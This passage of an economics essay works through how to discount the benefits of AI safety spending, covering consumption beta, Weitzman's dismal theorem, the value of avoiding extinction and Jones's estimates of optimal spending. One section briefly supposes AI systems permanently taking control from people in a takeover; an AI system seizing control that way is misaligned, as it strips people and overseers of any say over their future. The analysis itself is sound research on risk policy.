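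They first worked out each effect separately. Suppose climate damage rises with the square of warming and costs 5 percent of output. If technological progress is the only uncertainty, beta is about 2.2 when damage is proportional to output, and about 1.2 when a given temperature does the same absolute damage in a rich world as in a poor one. If the only uncertainty is how strongly the climate responds to emissions, beta is about −19. (Sandsmark and Vennemo measured beta against the level of consumption, not in percentage changes, so only the sign of their figure is comparable.)

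To combine the effects, Dietz and colleagues used a version of the DICE model with ten uncertain quantities, including productivity growth, population, the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide and the damage from warming. They drew 50,000 combinations of values, removed one billion tons of emissions in 2015 from each, and compared the benefits with consumption in later years. Beta was between 0.9 and 1 for the rest of this century. It then fell to about 0.5 by the early 2200s without strong climate policy, but stayed near 1 with deep emission cuts. Temporary but persistent shocks to productivity explained most of the result, and on their own gave a beta of 1.02 in 2025 and 1.06 in 2115.

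The main weakness of this result is the assumption about how damage grows with income. Weitzman objected to earlier calculations by Gollier, arguing that treating damage as a fraction of actual output "practically guarantees" a high beta. Weitzman thought most climate modelers had chosen a beta of one by default, because they find it hard to picture damage in any other way. Dietz and colleagues tried to meet this objection by letting the relation between income and damage vary around proportionality, but they acknowledged that there is very little evidence about this relation.

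Other papers reached conclusions closer to the insurance view. *Declining CO2 price paths* (Daniel, Litterman and Wagner, 2019) found that greater risk aversion raises the price society should put on emissions, and that this price should decline over time. *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices* (Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen) replied that the price should rise with the economy because damage is proportional to economic activity. *Structural Change and the Climate Risk Premium during the Green Transition* (Zhou and van der Ploeg, 2024) made the beta depend on how easily clean production can replace carbon-intensive production. In its model, cutting emissions works as insurance during the middle of the transition, from about 2050 to 2150, because it makes consumption less volatile.

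In *The Climate Risk Premium*, Lemoine (2015) separated the forces more finely. "Damage scaling" means that losses tend to grow with consumption, which makes emission cuts look like a risky investment. "Growth insurance" depends on whether cuts do more for later growth in poor worlds than in rich ones. It favors emission cuts if γ is above 1, partly because each additional ton of carbon dioxide traps less heat than the one before, so a ton matters less in a rich world that has already emitted a lot. Lemoine also included precaution, which leads a prudent planner to save more when future consumption is uncertain. In a 2016 version of the paper, uncertainty raised the social cost of carbon from $222 to $300 a ton. In the published version (Lemoine 2021), the increase was more than 20 percent over a 200-year horizon.

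This is consistent with a positive beta, because precaution lowers the risk-free rate itself, while beta determines how far a project's discount rate lies above or below it. Lemoine found that precaution outweighs damage scaling whenever γ is above 1, so uncertainty can make climate protection more valuable even if damage scaling raises its discount rate relative to the risk-free rate.

AI differs from climate change in the likely size of the loss. When damage is around 5 percent of output, ordinary uncertainty about growth can easily dominate the correlation, but an AI catastrophe could remove a much larger share of consumption within a few years. The method of Dietz and colleagues also doesn't carry over directly, because they estimated beta from the logarithm of the benefit in each simulated future. A program against AI catastrophe has zero benefit in futures where no catastrophe would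 have happened, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

A planner can avoid choosing a beta by valuing each future separately. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) does this by giving each simulated future a discount rate that depends on its own consumption growth. The average across futures then reflects the correlation between damage and growth, so the planner doesn't have to estimate it first. For AI, the planner would need a growth rate, a probability of catastrophe and a size of loss for each scenario. These are hard to forecast, but choosing a single beta would involve the same guesses implicitly.

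### Why a higher rate can go with a higher value

A high beta raises the discount rate, but it does not necessarily make a project less worthwhile, because benefits that grow with the economy are also larger on average when the economy is growing (Dietz and colleagues). In their formula, the present value increases with beta when beta is above γ − μ/σ², where μ is average consumption growth and σ is its volatility. With American growth of 2 percent, volatility of 4 percent and a γ of 2, the threshold is −10.5, and almost every project has a beta above that.

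The same thing happens in the AI example. Suppose a planner calculated the program's expected benefit as $1.5 billion by assuming a 10 percent loss in an economy of today's size. Discounted at the risk-free rate of 10.0 percent, that benefit is worth $549 million. But if the loss is always a tenth of consumption, and consumption grows on average to 2.1 times its present level, the expected benefit is $3.15 billion. For a project that restores part of the loss, the higher rate of 11.7 percent applies, and the benefit is worth $977 million. A planner who applied the higher rate to the $1.5 billion would include the correlation's effect on the discount rate but leave out the larger expected benefit.

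### Tail-hedged investments

Weitzman looked for a way to account for the insurance value of a project whose benefits usually rise with consumption. He calls an investment tail-hedged if its expected payoff stays above zero even as consumption falls toward zero. A toll road is not tail-hedged, because nobody would pay tolls in a ruined economy.

Whether AI safety is a good hedge against the worst collapses depends on what would cause them. Preventing AI catastrophes helps if the cause would be AI, but a program confined to AI may not help if it would be a pandemic or a nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about catastrophes this century that would kill more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow. AI safety is therefore a better hedge against the worst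 collapses if progress is rapid.

Weitzman splits a project's payoff into two parts. One is independent of the economy and the other is proportional to consumption. Weitzman suggests the preservation of life as a possible example of the independent part, if its value does not depend much on income. Beta here means the proportional part's share of the expected payoff. A planner discounts the independent part at the risk-free rate of 1 percent and the proportional part at the 7 percent return on shares, then adds the two values:

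e^(−rt) = (1 − beta) × e^(−0.01t) + beta × e^(−0.07t)

The formula averages discount factors, which are the values today of a dollar received later. The usual method averages the two rates instead, and with a beta of 0.5 it gives 4 percent at every horizon. Weitzman's rate also starts at 4 percent but declines with time:

| Years until the benefit | Weitzman's rate, beta 0.5 | Present value of $1 billion | Present value at a constant 4% |
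|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6% | $701 million | $670 million |
| 25 | 3.0% | $476 million | $368 million |
| 50 | 2.3% | $318 million | $135 million |
| 100 | 1.7% | $184 million | $18 million |

The rate declines because the proportional part of the payoff, which a planner discounts at 7 percent, loses present value much faster than the independent part, which is discounted at 1 percent. After a century, nearly all the remaining present value comes from the independent part. Averaging the discount factors instead of the rates makes the benefit about 5 percent more valuable over ten years and ten times as valuable over a hundred.

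The formula never gives a rate below the risk-free rate, since the independent part of the benefits is no larger in bad times than in good ones. The case for a low rate is stronger than Weitzman's model allows for when a program's benefits come mainly after a severe AI catastrophe. Weitzman left out projects with zero or negative covariance because the case for discounting them at a low rate was "almost too easy".

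For one-off public projects with no private equivalent, Weitzman proposed starting with a beta of 0.5, because that "would at least get a conversation going". The choice of beta matters much more than the method of averaging when the benefit will come soon. The present value of a benefit ten years away is little more than half as large with a beta of one as with a beta of zero.

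## What the equation says when nobody survives

In every calculation so far, somebody survives to consume what a safety program saves. The third premise, that economists can price the benefits of AI safety with the stochastic Euler equation, depends on this. After extinction, an extra unit of consumption would add no wellbeing, so M is zero in that state, as *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) also assumes.

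### Zero and infinity

The usual utility function gives a very different answer for a state just short of extinction. Its marginal utility is c^(−γ), which rises without limit as consumption, c, approaches zero. With a γ of 2, marginal utility is 100 times today's level at a tenth of today's consumption and 10,000 times at a hundredth.

The earlier three-state example shows what this does to discount rates. As before, the horizon is ten years, the catastrophe has a probability of 2 percent, and consumption is 1.2 in the ordinary state and 3 in the AI boom. Only consumption in the catastrophe changes:

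| Consumption in the catastrophe | M in the catastrophe | Value today of a guaranteed $100 | Risk-free rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | $61 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 90 | $237 | −8.6% |
| 0.01 | 9,048 | $18,153 | −52% |
| Extinction | 0 | $56 | 5.7% |

As long as people survive, a worse catastrophe makes a guaranteed payoff more valuable, because they would still receive it when they were desperate. If the catastrophe would leave them with 0.01, they would pay $18,153 today for $100 in ten years. All but $56 of that price comes from the 2 percent chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is extinction, the guarantee is worth nothing when it happens, and the risk-free rate is higher than for the mildest disaster in the table.

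The risk-free rate jumps at the level of consumption below which people can't survive. If that level is 0.05, the rate is −20.5 percent for a catastrophe that leaves people just above it and 5.7 percent for one that leaves them just below it.

Covariance with marginal utility cannot rank extinction against lesser disasters. If a payoff arrives only in a recoverable catastrophe, the covariance is positive and grows as the catastrophe gets worse. If the payoff arrives only after extinction, the covariance is negative, as it is for a payoff that arrives only in the boom. The negative sign is correct for a stockpile of food, which would be useless with nobody left to eat it, but it does not imply that extinction resembles a boom or that preventing extinction is worth nothing.

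A program that prevents extinction raises the probability that people will be alive, rather than delivering goods in states where everyone is dead. The Euler equation has no term for this change in probability, because its derivation holds the probability of each state fixed and adds a little consumption within the states.

For a recoverable catastrophe, a planner can still value prevention by averaging marginal utility over the whole recovery, as in the earlier comparison of preventing and softening a disaster. Suppose a program lowers the probability of the catastrophe in the table by a tenth of a percentage point, giving people the ordinary 1.2 in those cases. The program is worth 0.075 percent of this year's consumption if the catastrophe would have left them with 0.6, 0.83 percent if 0.1, and 9 percent if 0.01. As consumption in the catastrophe approaches zero, the program's value grows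 without limit. Treating extinction as the end of that sequence makes preventing it worth an infinite amount, while setting M to zero makes preventing it worth nothing. Both results come from using a formula for extra consumption to value a change in whether anyone is alive.

### The dismal theorem

Climate economists have argued at length about the infinite answer. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) studied E[M], the price today of one guaranteed unit of future consumption, when nobody knows how widely future consumption might vary. His "dismal theorem" is that this price can become arbitrarily large, no matter how much evidence people have gathered.

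The argument depends on whether probability falls faster than marginal utility rises as consumption approaches zero. With a γ of 2, a tenfold fall in consumption multiplies marginal utility by 100, so E[M] is finite only if each further tenfold fall eventually becomes more than 100 times less likely than the one before. The probabilities do fall that fast if the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve of known width.

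In practice, people have to estimate the bell curve's width from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the widths that the evidence allows produces a Student-t distribution, which looks much the same in the middle but has fatter tails, so extreme outcomes are more likely. Far enough into the tail, each further tenfold fall in consumption is almost as likely as the one before, but it still multiplies marginal utility by 100, so the sum grows without limit. More observations push the problem further into the tail, but no finite number removes it.

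Weitzman kept the sum finite by adding a floor, D, a starvation level of consumption below which a person dies. The floor depends on a parameter that resembles the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay to remove a small risk of death, scaled up to a whole life. With a γ of 2, the floor is about 0.01 if the parameter is 100 times a person's consumption, and about 0.001 if it is 1,000 times. Weitzman thought that 100 was roughly right for an individual life and that the figure for civilization was presumably much higher, but nobody knows how much. The theorem states that as this parameter rises, the floor approaches zero and E[M] grows without limit.

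The treatment of death in this model is odd. Below the floor, utility is zero at every level of consumption, so an extra unit should be worth nothing there. In calculating E[M], however, Weitzman gives those states the value of M at the floor, the highest in the model. The theorem doesn't depend on this choice. Even with M set to zero below the floor, E[M] would grow without limit as the floor fell, because of the people surviving just above it. The theorem is therefore about how much desperately poor survivors would value more consumption, not how bad extinction is.

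### Objections and limits on marginal utility

William Nordhaus thought the theorem applied much less widely than Weitzman suggested. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) used a simplified version to show that it requires both a very fat tail and a marginal utility with no upper limit. If the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k, so that a higher k means a thinner tail, expected marginal utility is finite whenever k is greater than γ − 1. Nordhaus also examined two databases of historical collapses in consumption and found their tails too thin for the theorem to apply. This is useful evidence about depressions and wars, but no historical database could include human extinction.

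Assuming unlimited marginal utility has consequences that few people would accept. Nordhaus imagines that society could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would otherwise reduce consumption to zero. Under the usual utility function, society should pay however small the chance of impact, even 1 in 10^20. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be prohibitively expensive.

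Nordhaus also objects that the theorem doesn't account for policy. An infinite expected loss is no reason to fund a program that can't affect the outcomes that make the loss infinite. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they would be irrelevant to the choice of an asteroid defense. Likewise, if AI safety research would help only with the milder failures, the worst ones would be irrelevant to the decision to fund it.

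Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, proposed putting a cap on marginal utility. In Pindyck's model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its original level, so ten degrees destroys 91 percent of it. Pindyck compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, both with about a 10 percent chance of exceeding 4.5 degrees. Marginal utility is 1 without warming, and it stops rising once consumption falls to a chosen level. With a γ of 2, Pindyck's formulas give these averages:

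| Consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the original level | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 1% | 13 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13 | 298 |
| No cap | 13 | Infinite |

Any cap removes the infinity. With a cap at 10 percent of original consumption, the thin-tailed distribution gives the higher figure, so a fat tail doesn't by itself justify more spending. But the table also supports Weitzman's argument in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), a reply to an earlier version of Nordhaus's objections. Weitzman agreed that removing the infinity is easy, but argued that the finite answer then depends heavily on how one removes it. Moving the cap from 1 percent to 0.1 percent of original consumption makes the fat-tailed figure almost five times as large, and nobody has evidence about marginal utility at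 either level. Weitzman added that Nordhaus's own climate model used the same utility function, with a γ of 2.

Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that the infinity should not guide policy. It would justify spending nearly everything on any threat with a fat enough tail, and Weitzman's 2009 list of possible rivals to climate change included pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems". As Pindyck points out, a society that would give up 10 percent of GDP to avoid each of twelve catastrophes cannot spend 120 percent of GDP avoiding them all. But Weitzman is right about the sensitivity, which should be at least as severe for AI as for climate change because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the tail. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011), a later version of the critique, concluded that there is no universal rule for when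 benefit-cost analysis applies.

A cap also leaves the problem of extinction unsolved. Pindyck suggests that marginal utility might level off at the value of a statistical life, or at some multiple of it to allow for lost future generations. But that value is what people pay to stay alive, whereas marginal utility is the benefit of one more unit of consumption to someone already alive. We therefore can't learn the value of survival by capping marginal utility.

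### Why prices cannot reveal the value of survival

The Euler equation contains marginal utility but not the level of utility, and the loss from death depends on the level. Suppose a living person's utility is b − 1/c, which corresponds to a γ of 2, and a dead person's utility is zero. The constant b is the part of the value of being alive that doesn't depend on consumption. Its derivative is zero, so marginal utility is 1/c² whatever the value of b. Changing b therefore leaves M unchanged in every state, along with all asset prices, the risk-free rate and every covariance. But the loss from death is b − 1/c, which rises one for one with b.

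| Constant b | Risk-free rate with a 2% chance of extinction | Consumption at which life is no better than death | Utility lost by dying when consumption is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 1 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 5.7% | 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 101 | 5.7% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1,001 | 5.7% | 0.001 | 1,000 |

A planner who knew every interest rate and share price in this economy could not tell which row was true. The constant would not affect anyone's choice between shares and bonds, because it adds the same amount to each option as long as the choice doesn't change the person's chance of survival. (Adding it to the utility of being dead as well would change nothing. What matters is the gap between the two.)

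Setting b to zero is still a choice. It makes a living person's utility −1/c, which is always negative, so death, which has a utility of zero, would count as an improvement. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) discusses this problem in a study of pandemics, which can kill many people while barely changing what the survivors consume. It notes that Robert Hall and Charles Jones added a positive constant to utility for a similar reason in their work on health spending.

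Weitzman's floor, D, is the constant b in another form. When γ is 2, b equals 1/D, so a floor of about 0.01 corresponds to a b of 101 and a floor of about 0.001 to a b of 1,001. In one of Weitzman's examples, society faces a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. To remove that risk, people would give up about 83 percent of their consumption with the lower floor and 33 percent with the higher one. The Euler equation is identical in both cases for anyone who stays above the floor.

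In Martin and Pindyck's formula, the value of a statistical life is the gap in utility between being alive and being dead, divided by expected marginal utility. The Euler equation contains only marginal utility, so the gap has to be estimated from other evidence, such as how much people pay to reduce their own risk of death.

This is a more serious problem for the third premise than an uncertain beta. A planner with a poor estimate of beta still knows the payoff and can try several discount rates. For extinction, the Euler equation doesn't give the size of the benefit, so the planner doesn't yet have a payoff to discount, at the risk-free rate or any other.

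### Two models with the same interest rate

Even a planner who knew the constant could not infer the value of preventing extinction from interest rates. Standard models add up each year's wellbeing, discounted for pure time preference, so the planner is indifferent to risk in total wellbeing. Suppose each year that civilization lasts produces one unit of wellbeing and there is no pure time preference. The planner would then be indifferent between another 100 years for certain and a coin toss between 200 years and immediate extinction.

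Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, call this a very peculiar assumption for catastrophes that end civilization. They compare the standard model with a "multiplicative" one, in which a total wellbeing of W counts as (1 − e^(−εW))/ε. When ε is positive, each addition to the total counts for less than the one before, so the planner would choose the certain 100 years. The multiplicative model has no pure time preference, but its planner still discounts the future because a collapse might come first, and an early collapse would be especially bad.

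If consumption and the risk of collapse are constant, a suitable ε gives both models the same interest rate. The two planners would then save the same amount but disagree about how much a lower risk of collapse is worth. Its value is 1 + ρ/h times as high in the multiplicative model, where h is the yearly probability of collapse. With the paper's ρ of 1.5 percent, the ratio is 2.5 when h is 1 percent and 16 when h is 0.1 percent.

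To see how this would affect policy, Bommier and colleagues matched both models to the growth and emissions in DICE and then let the risk of collapse rise with the amount of carbon in the atmosphere. A collapse would permanently cut consumption to $1,000 per person a year, about 85 percent below its starting level. Under a low risk schedule, the standard planner hardly departed from business as usual, while the multiplicative planner kept atmospheric carbon below twice its pre-industrial level. With the carbon-related risk 100 times as high, the standard planner chose roughly the same policy as the multiplicative planner had under the low schedule.

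They also tried a collapse to $10 per person a year, which they suggest could represent extinction. Both planners then cut emissions much more sharply. The paper sets utility to zero at the post-collapse level of consumption, so lowering that level amounts to raising b. In the standard model, this greatly changes the best policy but leaves the business-as-usual interest rate unchanged.

The two models nearly agree when ρ is 0.1 percent, because the standard planner becomes as cautious as the multiplicative one. A planner who gives future wellbeing almost full weight therefore has little reason to worry about which model to use. For other planners, the choice is partly ethical. Aversion to risk in the total means preferring a known number of deaths to a gamble with the same average, and some philosophers and economists reject that preference because they care more about sharing risk equally.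 Bommier and colleagues don't say which model is right, but they object to leaving out this kind of risk aversion just to make the mathematics easier.

### Loss of control with survivors

The equation still works if people permanently lose control to AI systems but stay alive, because a planner could apply it to each later year. If their consumption fell to 0.1, a unit of consumption would be worth 90 times as much as a unit today, as in the table of catastrophes. If the AI systems kept them as rich as in the boom, a unit would be worth a tenth as much as today.

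If a quarter of the 2 percent risk is extinction, roughly the share Redwood Research estimates for a takeover, and the rest leaves everyone with 0.1, the risk-free rate is −6.5 percent. It is −8.6 percent if everyone survives for certain and 5.7 percent if nobody does. The survivors' hardship therefore determines almost all of the rate, even though extinction is the worst outcome.

The equation also leaves out any harm that losing control would do to people whose consumption stayed the same. Someone who is well fed but has no say in the future might be much worse off than a free person with the same income. If that harm doesn't depend on consumption, it works like a reduction in b, which lowers the person's wellbeing without changing M. A planner could use the equation to value the goods that people would lose along with their control over AI, but would need another method to value the control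 itself.

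## Valuing a lower probability of extinction

A program against extinction makes survival more likely rather than providing benefits in a catastrophe, so its benefit is a slightly larger chance of the wellbeing that survivors would have. A planner can value this benefit by calculating how much consumption people should give up today for it.

### The formula

Suppose extinction may happen T years from now, with a probability p that falls as people spend more on preventing it. V_T stands for all the wellbeing that survivors have ahead of them at that date, on a scale where death counts as zero. If people spend x today, the part of their expected wellbeing that depends on x is

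u(c_0 − x) + (1 − p(x)) × e^(−ρT) × E[V_T]

where E is the average over the futures in which they survive. One more unit of spending costs u'(c_0) in wellbeing now. A small program that lowers p by Δp adds Δp × e^(−ρT) × E[V_T] to expected wellbeing. Dividing by u'(c_0) converts this into today's consumption, so the program is worth

Δp × e^(−ρT) × E[V_T] / u'(c_0)

Today's marginal utility is the only one in the formula, because people pay today. The level of utility, which is missing from the Euler equation, enters through V_T. (Other dangers make V_T smaller, since survivors may soon die of something else.)

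The level of utility has to be estimated from what people pay for safety. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a value of a statistical life of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption per person. If utility is b − 1/c and today's consumption is 1, a year of life is worth b − 1 years of consumption, so b is 7.

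The billion-dollar program in the opening example lowered the probability of a $15 trillion loss by one in ten thousand, and whether to fund it depended on the discount rate. Suppose it instead lowered the probability of extinction in ten years by the same amount. Someone who is 40 today would then have 30 years left to live, worth $7.5 million at $250,000 a year. If we treat all 340 million Americans as 40-year-olds and set ρ at 1 percent, the program is worth $231 billion to them alone. At 7 percent, it is still worth $127 billion. To justify its cost, the program would need to lower the probability of extinction by only one in 2.3 million if ρ is 1 percent, or one in 1.3 million if ρ is 7 percent.

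These large numbers rest on the value of a statistical life, which economists designed for small risks. In their study of pandemics, Martin and Pindyck stress that people would pay far more than this value to avoid certain death. Adding it up across a population also may not make sense. At $10 million each, Americans' lives come to $3,400 trillion, which is more than a century of US GDP and more than Americans could pay. Multiplying by a small Δp avoids this problem as long as the resulting bill is small compared with people's incomes. Most of the estimates that Martin and Pindyck cite are around $10 million per life, but one study of soldiers' decisions to re-enlist found only $3 to $4 million.

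### Why the growth part of the discount rate cancels

A planner could also treat survival like any other future benefit by finding its monetary value at date T and discounting that value to today. This gives the same answer if the planner does both steps consistently.

Measured in date-T consumption, survival is worth V_T / u'(c_T). The stochastic discount factor converts date-T consumption into today's, so the present value is

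V_T / u'(c_T) × e^(−ρT) × u'(c_T) / u'(c_0) = e^(−ρT) × V_T / u'(c_0)

People's marginal utility at date T appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels, leaving ρ as the only discount rate. If they are richer, each dollar they have is worth less to us today, but their lives are worth more dollars by the same proportion.

Suppose the horizon is thirty years, ρ is 1 percent, γ is 2 and consumption grows at 2 percent a year. The discount rate for consumption is then 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 percent. Suppose also that V_T is constant, so people thirty years from now will have as much wellbeing ahead of them as people do today.

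| | Today | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 1 | 1.82 |
| Marginal utility | 1 | 0.30 |
| Money value of a life at that date | $10 million | $33.2 million |
| Value today of $1 at that date | $1 | $0.22 |
| Value today of saving a life at that date | $10 million | $7.4 million |

Over thirty years, discounting at 5 percent multiplies the benefit by 0.22, and the rising money value of life multiplies it by 3.3. The product is 0.74, the same as discounting at 1 percent over that period.

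People put a higher dollar value on their lives as they grow richer, so a discount rate that accounts for growth should be applied to the future value of life rather than today's. Discounting today's value of $10 million at 5 percent gives $2.2 million, less than a third of the correct figure. Over a hundred years, the same mistake understates the value of survival by a factor of 55.

### The consumption beta of survival

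The cancellation also means that the money value of preventing extinction rises with consumption. If V_T is constant, this value is proportional to c^γ, so a 1 percent rise in consumption raises it by about γ percent. Survival therefore has a consumption beta of about γ, even if the cause of extinction is unrelated to the economy. The second premise of the argument for a low rate, that the benefits of AI safety are uncorrelated with marginal utility, is therefore false in this case.

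Suppose, as in an earlier example, that consumption in ten years will be either 1.2 (the ordinary world) or 3 (the boom), with equal chances, and that extinction is equally likely in both worlds. In the ordinary world, a life will be worth $14.4 million, and a dollar then is worth 63 cents today. In the boom, a life will be worth $90 million, and a dollar then is worth 10 cents today. Saving a life is therefore worth $9.0 million today in either world, which is $10 million discounted at 1 percent for ten years.

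Under the rule for uncorrelated payoffs, the planner would discount the expected money value of a life, $52.2 million, at the risk-free rate of 10.1 percent. This gives a present value of $19 million, more than twice the right answer. The correct rate for that expected value is 17.5 percent. If the planner instead discounts today's $10 million at the risk-free rate, the result is $3.6 million, which is far too low.

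Discounting today's value of life at the risk-free rate can still give the right answer by coincidence. Weitzman's risk-free rate of 1 percent equals the ρ in these examples, so a planner who used that rate would make no error. With the 4.9 percent risk-free rate of the three-state example, the same method would undervalue survival by about a third over ten years.

V_T will probably not stay constant, but with a γ of 2, growth cannot change it much. A year of life yields utility of 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today, 6.45 after thirty years of 2 percent growth, and never more than 7. In the thirty-year example, that growth would raise the present value of saving a life from $7.4 million to about $8 million.

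For the same reason, the program's value hardly depends on whether extinction is more likely in a boom. A year of life yields 6.17 in the ordinary world and 6.67 in the boom. If extinction were five times as likely in the boom, and the program removed the same fraction of the risk in each world, its value would rise by less than 3 percent. The same assumption added almost 6 percentage points to the discount rate for preventing a recoverable catastrophe.

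### Evidence on the rising value of life

The cancellation depends on people valuing their lives much more highly as they get richer, but empirical estimates suggest a smaller increase than the theory requires. With a γ of 2 and a b of 7, the value of a statistical life should rise by about 2.2 percent for each 1 percent rise in consumption. Martin and Pindyck cite estimates of only 0.5 to 0.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides on Jones's later paper, Lashkari puts the range at 0.5 to 1 percent and infers a γ between 0.3 and 0.8.

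The growth part of the discount rate cancels for any γ, as long as the planner uses the same γ throughout. A planner who combined the 5 percent discount rate with the measured response would be using two different values of γ, and would value saving a life in thirty years at about $3.1 million, less than half the $7.4 million in the table. If γ were about 0.4, the discount rate for consumption would be 1.8 percent instead of 5 percent, and saving a life would again be worth about $8 million.

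Asset prices suggest a γ well above 1, but choices about personal safety suggest a γ below 1, and a single utility function may not describe both kinds of behavior. If not, the present value of survival is less certain than the algebra implies. Discounting today's value of life at the full consumption rate is still hard to defend, because it assumes that richer people would pay no more to stay alive.

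### When time preference cancels too

Some choices about extinction do not depend on ρ either. In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, society decides how long to run an AI system that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of killing everyone. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that any survivors then consume the same amount forever. With N people, the loss from one more year of AI use is δ × v(c) × N/ρ, where δ is the yearly risk and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The gain is g × N/ρ, where g is the growth rate. N/ρ appears in both the loss and the gain, so it cancels, and society should stop when v(c) reaches g/δ, which is 10.

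The answer then depends mainly on γ. With a γ of 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 percent. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. With a γ of 1, v(c) rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so society would run the system for 40 years, until consumption was 55 times today's level, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, g/δ would be 5, which is below today's v(c) of 6, so society should not run the system at all.

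The philosopher Toby Ord showed that this result holds much more widely. The discount rate can vary over time, the population can follow any path, and there can be other extinction risks, as long as the choice does not affect them. The gamble must happen now, and success must multiply wellbeing by the same factor at every later date. Discounting then shrinks the possible gain and the possible loss by the same proportion. Someone deciding whether to take a 10 percent risk of extinction to make all future life 20 percent better does not need to know ρ.

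Paying for AI safety is different because people pay now and benefit later. Marginal utility at date T cancels, but the discount factor e^(−ρT) remains. Ord notes that discounting also matters when society considers delaying a technology to make it safer, which is one of the main things AI safety policies might do.

A lower ρ does not always favor caution, either. In a second model, Jones considers accepting a one-time extinction risk in exchange for unlimited consumption, with a γ of 2. When the rate of time preference minus the birth rate falls from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, the largest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI would also halve the ordinary death rate, the same fall raises the largest acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because longer lives are worth more to a planner who gives the future more weight.

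### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

The later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given. A representative person divides income between consumption, c, and spending on prevention, x, to maximize u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where δ(x) is now the one-time extinction risk and β discounts for pure time preference. Spending is optimal when u'(c) = −δ'(x) × β × V. This is the valuation formula again, with −δ'(x) as the fall in extinction probability from one more unit of spending.

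Jones calculates that if a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. If the danger lies within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

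The full model needs an assumption about effectiveness. In the baseline, no amount of spending can remove more than half of the 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Devoting a whole year's GDP to prevention would remove half of the removable part, lowering the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. Jones also varies one assumption at a time:

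| Assumption | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Value of life is $5 million | 8.3 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |

The baseline places no value on future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to reduce catastrophic risks than governments do.

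The discount rate has a modest effect over ten years. Raising the rate from 1 percent to 7 percent in Jones's equation lowers optimal spending to about 9 percent of GDP, slightly more than if the value of life were halved.

Because most of the inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values. The extinction risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that spending could remove from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. The best policy was to spend at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the simulations, but to spend nothing in 33.1 percent, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When Jones let the risk range up to 10 percent, average optimal spending rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of simulations where it was best to spend nothing fell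 to 12.8 percent. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

These percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's assumptions. In the model, a person's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting, so lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent is worth 0.3 years of consumption. That reduction costs a year's GDP, all of which the model treats as consumption, so people would pay more than three times what the benefit is worth. Yet the baseline policy spends 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, or about 1.6 years' GDP.

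The discrepancy seems to come from the length of the model's period. Ten years of spending reduce the risk, but the equation compares the value of life with the cost of only one year of spending. If we count all ten years of cost, the best level of spending at baseline is zero. A 5 percent risk would justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year, and justifying 15.8 percent would require a 10 percent risk. The same correction would raise the share of simulations with no spending.

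This does not undermine the valuation formula or the $100,000 figure, and the case for large spending still holds for anyone who thinks the risk is much higher than 1 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But at a risk of 1 percent, the case for spending holds only if prevention works considerably better than Jones's baseline assumes.

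### How well prevention works

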